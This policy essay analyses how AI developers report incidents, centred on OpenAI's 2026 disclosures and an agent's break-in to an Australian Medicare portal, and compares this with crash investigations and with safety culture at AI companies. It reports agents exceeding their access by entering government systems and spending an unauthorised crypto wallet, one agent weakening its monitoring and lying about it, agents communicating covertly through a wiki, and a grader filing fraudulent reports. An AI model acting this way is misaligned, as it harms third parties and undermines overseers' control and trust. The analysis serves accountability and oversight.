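A federal law could displace the state laws, and California's does not apply where federal law overrides it. Both states can accept reports made under a federal standard, but California can do so only if the standard is at least as strict as its own. President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation days before Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, as the National Law Review noted. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the main threat to these reporting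 duties is an act of Congress or a court ruling.

### Near misses mostly don't count

None of the incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 is known to have killed or injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion of damage, so only the deception clause of California's definition could apply. The agent that weakened OpenAI's monitoring and then lied about it comes closest to meeting that clause, but OpenAI would still have to conclude that this behavior showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. A company judging its own model has an interest in deciding that it did not. The Medicare breach seems not to qualify, because nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI.

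The EU code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches fits such cases better. But it probably wouldn't have applied to the Medicare breach, because the Act regulates models that companies supply in Europe, and the breach involved an internal model acting in Australia.

The car order has the same gap because it covers only crashes. Waymo did not have to report a car that illegally passed a school bus without hitting anyone. The gap matters more for AI, because near misses are some of the best evidence about harms that have not happened yet.

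A law could list a few events that a developer must always report: an agent enters another organisation's system without permission, gets out of its isolated environment, or switches off its monitoring. An engineer can recognise any of these without estimating catastrophic risk. A short list would also address the usual objection about volume. If Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records a week, no regulator could read a report on each.

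Aviation handles less clear-cut cases through a separate confidential system. American pilots can report near misses to NASA, which removes their names, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for accidental violations if pilots report them within ten days. A similar system could work for AI developers' staff, but a developer should not get leniency if it reports a breach confidentially without telling the victim.

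### Who knew about the Medicare breach, and when

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister released in November 2026. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data.

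Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the Guardian and other outlets, fills in some later dates. Times are Australian Eastern Standard Time:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 am | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
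| 11 September, 2:12 pm | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 14 September | They begin checking whether the weakness is real |
| 15 September | They confirm it and notify the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
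| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |

It was still 18 June in the United States when the breach happened, which is the date some accounts give.

OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for the first 54 days. It found the breach only because it was searching billions of old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident. It then took 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. Only better monitoring could have shortened the first delay, but a reporting deadline could have shortened the second. If California's 15-day deadline had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August. New York's 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 15 August.

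OpenAI told Bot Mutiny's readers nothing directly, but it concedes in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI delayed contacting those affected because "we wanted to understand more of the facts", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He said the company had learned that it was better to share partial information.

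The explanation is believable, but OpenAI could have foreseen that waiting was risky. The agent got in through a weakness that let anyone run instructions on the server without an account. Services Australia started fixing it around 14 September, more than a month after OpenAI had documented the breach, and somebody else could have exploited it in that time. The agency needed to know about the weakness long before it needed a full account of the agent's behaviour.

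Some evidence suggests that OpenAI did not deliberately conceal the breach. OpenAI sent the email, and Kwon agreed that the breach might never have become known otherwise. But Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said that Altman had not mentioned the breach. The published record does not show whether Altman knew about it.

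Australia's government was slow too. OpenAI had emailed an address meant for tips from the public, which Gibson (2026) describes in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* as a general email address. Nobody read the message for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). His complaint is fair, but the government might have taken just as long to read an earlier email to the same address and pass it on.

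### What OpenAI has published

Until September 2026 OpenAI had no fixed rule for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board and that the company had kept quiet about it for weeks. OpenAI replied that neither it nor other AI researchers "yet have a clear standard for how to report misalignment" (quoted in TechRadar). Misalignment here means a model doing something its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted.

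On 16 September OpenAI published its own voluntary standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on events from the previous six months. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes these as the first reports under the framework. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that OpenAI was introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally.

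A month later, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The earliest dated from January and the latest from 6 October. May and June accounted for most of them, and it took OpenAI months to find these cases or make them public. It learned of three of the four newest cases only in August or September.

In one of those incidents, which OpenAI rated critical, a model bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money to make a payment. Both models had written notes questioning whether they should proceed. In the October case, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

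These reports contain useful detail about causes. In the one on the hospital data, OpenAI admits that its automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct, so the company's training may have rewarded the break-in. A developer worried only about its image would have left that out. But the report does not name the government whose website the model entered, and OpenAI did not immediately answer when Fortune asked.

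The 19 cases can't show how often OpenAI's agents misbehave, because OpenAI chose which incidents to publish and how to rate them, and it has not said how many tasks its agents completed without trouble. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. One incident can affect several organisations, so the 19 cases could account for all of these notifications, but the public list may also omit many incidents.

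The count also depends on how hard the company looks. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of old records, so it may well publish more cases even if its newer agents behave better. A developer that never searched would have nothing to publish, so regulators should not treat a low count as a sign of safety.

Regulators can also demand records that a company has not volunteered. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection inquiry, reportedly asking for documents on safety incidents. A subpoena could reveal whether a published account omitted something important. But it is a poor substitute for a reporting duty, because the agency has to know what to ask for and the answers arrive too late to limit the damage.

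### What a first report should contain

Cruise met its deadline for a first report, but the report left out the dragging. OpenAI's email to Services Australia came late, but it was fairly specific about what the agent had done on the server. An adequate report must be prompt, include everything the company knows about the incident, and state what it doesn't know. The draft below applies the lessons of Cruise's mistakes to the Medicare breach. Its entries use facts that emerged later, some of which OpenAI may not have known in mid-August.

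| Element | What went wrong at Cruise | Entry for the Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Full sequence, with times | The narrative ended at the collision | While researching medical spending, the agent failed to get data from a health institute, then found a way to run instructions on the Medicare statistics server without an account |
| Everything after the first failure | The report omitted the dragging | The agent read program files and settings, listed files, created a test file, and took public and non-public data |
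| Known harm, and how the developer looked for it | Staff gathered evidence but nobody had the job of studying it | The agent took non-public data; a review of its records found no access to patient records or passwords |
| What is unknown | Cruise told reporters that the car had stopped at once, before checking | Whether agents entered other Australian systems; whether anyone else has used the same weakness |
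| Safeguards that were missing or failed | Cruise planned to explain the car's movement only if asked | The agent lacked the safeguards of public models, and nobody noticed the breach for about eight weeks |
| What the recipient should do now | The regulator had to ask again for the full video | Close the weakness in the reporting interface and keep the server's logs |
| Who signed it | A paralegal who did not know about the dragging wrote the report | An engineer who has read the agent's records, and a senior executive |
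| Next update | The ten-day report repeated the omission | A fixed date within a week, even if there is no news |

The entry on unknowns would have been useful in Australia. Bot Mutiny reported on 3 October that OpenAI's model had reached four government systems, and by 6 October OpenAI had confirmed that the model had reached at least five websites. A first report saying the search was continuing would have warned other agencies to check their own systems.

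The people who sign the report should confirm that it includes every important fact the company knows, since approval alone achieved little at Cruise. To prepare the update, someone should check each line of the original report against the latest evidence, not just ask colleagues for news.

The developer should tell the affected organisation first, within a day, because it may have a security weakness to fix. The developer should telephone as well as write, and keep trying until someone responsible for security confirms receipt. It could send the regulator the full report within 72 hours. None of the American rules on AI incidents described here clearly requires a developer to warn an organisation whose systems its agent broke into, which is a serious omission.

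A law could let the developer delay its public account of an incident until it has repaired the weakness or 90 days have passed, whichever comes first, because publishing the details before the repair would help attackers. Without the 90-day limit, a slow repair could keep the incident secret indefinitely.

Early reports will sometimes be wrong, and developers will delay reporting if regulators punish honest mistakes. Regulators should therefore penalise failing to correct a mistake much more heavily than making one. Cruise's press statement was an honest error at first, and became deceptive only when staff kept repeating it after they knew the car had dragged the pedestrian.

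OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting, which the government is considering. That support is easy to give before the rules are written, and the companies would show more commitment by backing a definition of reportable incidents that covers break-ins like this one.

### Should an independent body investigate?

Even a good report is the developer's own account. In 2017 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the NTSB, to investigate serious failures without deciding who should pay for them. The crash investigations support this idea, because the independent NTSB examined how Uber managed safety, while the firms Cruise hired did not examine how Cruise managed it.

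OpenAI has accepted some outside scrutiny. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* announced that two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, would publish an independent report on the incident. Both groups probably understand AI agents better than any government investigator would at first. But a research group can see a developer's records only if the developer agrees, and the next developer to have an incident may refuse.

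The US tried something similar for cybersecurity in 2022, when it set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and industry experts, to study major breaches. In 2024, after hackers linked to China had read senior American officials' email, the board concluded that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. This suggests that such a board can criticise a powerful company in public. But it could not compel anyone to give evidence, some of its members worked for technology firms, and the Trump administration dismissed the whole board in January 2025. An AI investigator would need its own legal basis, as the NTSB has, to survive a change of government.

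Security is a serious objection, because attackers could use an investigator's files to break into servers or defeat a safeguard. Investigators could avoid much of this risk by reading logs on the developer's premises, and they would rarely need a copy of the model's weights. They could also publish what failed without explaining how to exploit it, much as OpenAI described the Medicare weakness to Services Australia in a few sentences.

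Companies will also say that an investigation exposes trade secrets. California's law lets developers redact secrets from the safety documents they must publish, but they have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The same rule would suit accident reports. It would have made it harder for Tesla to withhold whole crash narratives, since the company would have had to justify each redaction.

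A developer's staff could be reluctant to talk to investigators if they fear lawsuits. An AI investigator's reports could have the same protection as the NTSB's accident reports, which can't be used as evidence in suits for damages. The people an agent harms would still need evidence, so the protection should cover the investigator's conclusions but leave the developer's logs available to courts. Developers would also have to preserve those logs. The car in *Benavides v. Tesla* held its own copy of the data, but an agent that runs on its developer's computers may leave no independent copy.

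Finding experts is probably the hardest problem for an agency that investigates AI incidents, because developers can pay far more than the government and understand their own models best. The agency could borrow engineers from the company involved, as the NTSB does, if it also borrowed experts from research groups and rival developers, who would be quicker to notice an explanation that suited the company.

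An investigator of AI incidents would have to work faster than the NTSB, which published its final report on the Tempe crash 20 months after the crash. By then an AI developer would have replaced the model several times. The investigator could publish the basic sequence of events within a month and the causes later, since other developers can check for the same weakness as soon as they know what happened.

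The Medicare breach also crossed a border. Australia could question OpenAI's executives, but the agent's records belonged to an American company. International aviation rules let the country where an aircraft crashes lead the investigation and the country that built it take part. Without a similar agreement for AI, a government whose systems an agent enters will depend on the developer for most of the evidence.

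## What do the crash findings say about safety culture inside AI companies?

The NTSB traced Uber's failings to an inadequate safety culture. Safety culture is the shared values, attitudes and habits that determine how an organisation handles risk. Outsiders can't observe an AI company's values directly, but they could check the documents and records produced by each part of a safety management system (policy, risk management, assurance and promotion) before an accident. On paper, the leading AI companies are well ahead of Uber in 2018, which had no formal safety plan. The public evidence is weakest on assurance and staff training, two areas where the NTSB also found Uber lacking.

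### Who can stop a launch?

The broadest public comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Five of the nine had published a safety framework of their own:

| Company | Who decides on a release | Who can overrule the decision | Outside audit in the framework |
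|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive, with a Responsible Scaling Officer | Unclear; the board and a separate trust learn of each decision | Yearly review of whether the company followed its main procedures |
| OpenAI | Senior leaders, advised by a safety group | A board committee | Security controls only |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "governance function" | Nobody named | None |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer | Unclear; the board has general oversight | None |
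| xAI | Not stated | Nobody named | None |

Anthropic's officer is the clearest example of a named person responsible for safety, a role Uber lacked. OpenAI's board committee has the strongest formal power to overrule executives, but its members can use it only if they learn of a problem in time. None of the five frameworks assigns the launch decision to someone with no stake in launching, and Uber had the same weakness.

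The institute's reviewers complained that companies' risk management rarely includes numerical thresholds, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. Only OpenAI disclosed when outside testing took place relative to its own use of a model. The outside testers finished after staff had been using the model widely for some time. OpenAI has since described a safety review that comes before staff use.

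Checks on how well AI companies manage safety are limited. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that audits of how AI organisations manage safety are uncommon. Anthropic's yearly review will cover whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they worked. An Illinois law, SB 315, goes further than California's by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the auditor checks compliance with the law.

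A company can comply with its safety framework even when the framework has a serious gap. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had fully implemented its framework, yet the framework does not identify anyone who can halt a launch. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that an organisation can complete every safety process it has and still cause a catastrophe.

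There is little public evidence on staff training. Anthropic says it periodically trains relevant staff on their duties in an incident, and OpenAI lets employees read summaries of its safety group's test results. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the institute it had held at least one full emergency drill in the previous 12 months. Instead of a drill, OpenAI pointed to a real emergency in 2025, when it withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much. Nobody has verified Z.ai's claim, and the reviewers gave the company an F for governance, so its answer about drills is weak evidence about the rest of its safety work.

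### Evidence of commercial pressure

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside groups days instead of months to test some new models. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That is plausible, but automation only speeds up tests that someone has already designed. It doesn't replace the weeks in which a tester might find a danger nobody had thought to test for.

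The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had replaced them. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic may consider how little risk its model adds to the risk from competitors, but its board and trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on this argument.

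The companies have a reasonable case for continuing, since one careful developer can't prevent a catastrophe by stopping if careless ones carry on. But every developer can make this argument at once. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Their combined risk is about 9.6%, and if one stops, it falls only to about 7.8%. Each company can truthfully say that about four-fifths of the risk would remain without it, so none of them stops.

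These clauses don't determine what a company will do in practice. After the institute had collected its evidence, OpenAI twice paused some of its work without waiting for rivals to do the same.

OpenAI's preparations for a stock market listing have raised a different concern. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. TNW conceded it should have asked for comment before publishing. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks.

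That arrangement puts the people who assess a danger next to the engineers who can fix it. It could also leave gaps between specialities, as at Uber, where no team covered operational safety. The Hugging Face incident involved hacking skill, weak isolation and missing monitoring, so a specialist in any one of these could have missed the combination. Much depends on whether the head of safety has the time and authority to combine the specialists' findings.

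Staff departures are harder to interpret. OpenAI's previous head of safety left in July 2026, and its ethics lead and chief futurist have also left. But TNW cites a count of twelve executives who left that year, including the heads of commercial functions, so the turnover was not confined to safety. Jan Leike, who led an earlier safety team, has accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in favour of new products. He knew the company from the inside, but he left in 2024 for Anthropic, a competitor.

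Listing on a stock exchange could strengthen or weaken a company's safety culture. Investors want growth and low costs, which makes a safety team look expensive. But a listed company also has to tell investors about serious risks to its business, which could expose problems. The order of events at OpenAI doesn't show that the listing caused the reorganisation.

### How warnings travel

Robbie Miller sent his warning directly to Uber's executives, whereas the Cruise contractor's photographs went into a database that nobody was assigned to study. Whistleblower protection helps mainly in cases like Miller's.

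California's SB 53 forbids AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the authorities about a breach of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee who used it monthly updates on the investigation. Such updates would have made it harder for Uber's managers to leave the email unaddressed.

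But the California protection is narrow. It covers employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and many engineers. The danger they report must also be catastrophic, unless the developer has broken the law. Miller wrote about careless drivers and frequent minor damage. An AI employee with a similar complaint, such as that agents often run with their monitoring switched off, might struggle to meet the legal test.

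EU law protects more people. The AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act, and the directive covers contractors, suppliers' staff and former workers as well as employees. The EU's voluntary code of practice also lists an annual reminder of the whistleblower policy and a ban on retaliation as examples of a healthy risk culture.

Anthropic and OpenAI publish their whistleblowing policies, while Google and Meta described theirs to the Future of Life Institute. It scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on a long list of features:

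| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Anonymous reporters can exchange messages with investigators | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Company acknowledges a report within seven days | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can't block safety reports | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Company watches for retaliation for a year after a case ends | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

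A zero may mean only that the institute found no information. Some scores are also hard to reconcile with its other evidence. The institute scored Anthropic zero on whether it has a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, but noted elsewhere that complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer go to a board member.

Non-disparagement agreements, in which departing staff promise not to criticise the company, became a public issue at OpenAI in 2024. Former employees objected that they could lose their shares if they spoke out. That year, current and former staff of several AI companies signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the letter in its discussion of whistleblower protection. Anthropic publicly renounced such clauses in severance agreements in July 2024. Under its current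 policy, no such clause may stop anyone from raising a safety concern or revealing that the clause exists.

Meta's conduct shows why a written policy is not enough. The company told the institute that it protects staff who report problems in good faith, but it also obtained an arbitration ruling that bars a former director from promoting a critical memoir, with a penalty of $50,000 per breach. Although the memoir is not a warning about an AI model, the ruling would give an employee with such a warning reason to hesitate.

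Paying whistleblowers might encourage more people to come forward. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) recommends giving them a share of the penalty, as well as anonymity and protection from retaliation. It found that 13% of the whistleblowers it studied had received death threats. But even a 30% share of the maximum penalty under current California law would be $300,000 per violation, and a senior AI researcher could lose far more than that in pay and stock.

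Legal protection would not have helped Cruise's contractors, who had already handed over their evidence. Nor would it have helped the OpenAI team that saw agents on the internet in May 2026, because that sighting meant little to the leaders handling the July outage. These cases call for a named person who reads such reports and must brief whoever makes the next decision.

### How outsiders have graded the companies

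For its index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside researchers then graded the companies, each in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Governance and accountability, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- |
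| Meta | D | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

Small differences in these grades mean little. The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute added two indicators and a reviewer between editions. OpenAI's overall grade is C in the 2026 report's table and C+ in its text. Companies also get credit under one indicator for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence, which measures agreement with a policy more than safe practice.

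The larger gaps, such as the one between Anthropic and xAI, are more informative, but they partly reflect how much each company publishes. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey, and the institute could not verify the answers of the other five. It also acknowledges that focusing on documented practices may undervalue safety culture.

Scores based on documents can reward good wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 75% for strong risk culture, citing its framework's mention of embedding "risk-aware practices" in daily work. Uber could have scored well by the same method because it had a rule banning phones.

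### Is "safety culture" too vague to be useful?

Some critics think companies misuse the idea of safety culture. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, draws on the sociologist Susan Silbey's work to warn against treating culture like an operating system that engineers can install. Culture affects which safety measures people consider possible and legitimate, but someone still has to carry them out. A campaign to make Uber's managers care more about safety would have achieved little unless somebody then watched the cabin video.

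Another objection is that investigators usually diagnose a bad culture after an accident, when they already know which lapses mattered. Barkett and colleagues base their argument on the space shuttle Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, which all ended in disaster, so they can't show how many organisations had the same habits and no accident. Research on "high-reliability organisations" can have the opposite problem if it starts with organisations with good records. A study that measured the culture of many companies before any accidents would be better evidence, but there are too few frontier AI developers for one.

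Defenders reply that a good safety culture has observable signs. Koopman says that in a strong one, everyone has an incentive to bring problems to management and good reason to believe that management will act. An outsider can check for both without waiting for a crash. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly recommends that auditors check whether a company has safety policies and whether it looks for hidden weaknesses before they cause incidents.

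The US Navy created SUBSAFE, a favourite example of safety culture, to keep submarine hulls watertight after it lost Thresher in 1963. *Reflections on safety* reports that no submarine certified under the programme has been lost since. Scorpion, which sank in 1968, had not been certified. The essay attributes its loss to schedule pressure and weak commitment to the new programme, although the cause remains disputed. SUBSAFE inspectors know what to look for because the hazard is familiar. An AI developer can copy the programme's independent checks, but a checklist written for one model may not cover the next one's capabilities.

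The critics are right that "poor safety culture" explains little by itself. But the practices its defenders cite, such as the drug tests Uber skipped, are still worth checking, because each one is useful whether or not it reveals anything about a company's values.

### What outsiders could check

| Practice | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff can stop a launch | Their written authority, and every case in which leaders overruled them | Leaders keep no record of objections |
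| Managers act on warnings | Ten staff reports chosen at random, followed from the first message to the decision | Reports with no owner or no reply |
| Testers get enough time | The dates on which testers received the model and leaders approved it | Approval before the testers finished |
| Staff follow minor rules | Records for a dull rule, such as closing the accounts of contractors who have left | Gaps that nobody had noticed |
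| The company can halt a model quickly | An unannounced drill, timed by the outsider | The stop works only when its designer is present |
| Staff feel free to object | An anonymous survey by an outside body, and the standard exit agreement | Many staff fear the consequences of speaking up |

An outside reviewer should choose which reports and rules to examine, because a company that knows the choice in advance can tidy those records first. The Future of Life Institute suggests that in a staff survey, at least 70% should agree they can raise safety concerns without fear. Employees who own shares may give reassuring answers, so the survey is weaker evidence than the records.

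Examining an AI company's safety culture would require access to the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. Apollo is one of the four groups in OpenAI's pilot of outside assessors, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the crash investigations support it. Testing the car could not have shown the NTSB how rarely Uber checked its drivers.

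OpenAI's pilot for embedding outside assessors is a modest start. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months inside the company studying whether models try to undermine its control over them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

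Apollo's and Transluce's assignments cover models and tests, not how managers respond to warnings from staff. OpenAI's rules for the pilot provide for discussions with employees, so a later phase could trace what happened to a sample of their warnings. Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly what limited its work, so it could tell readers if OpenAI withheld records of those warnings.
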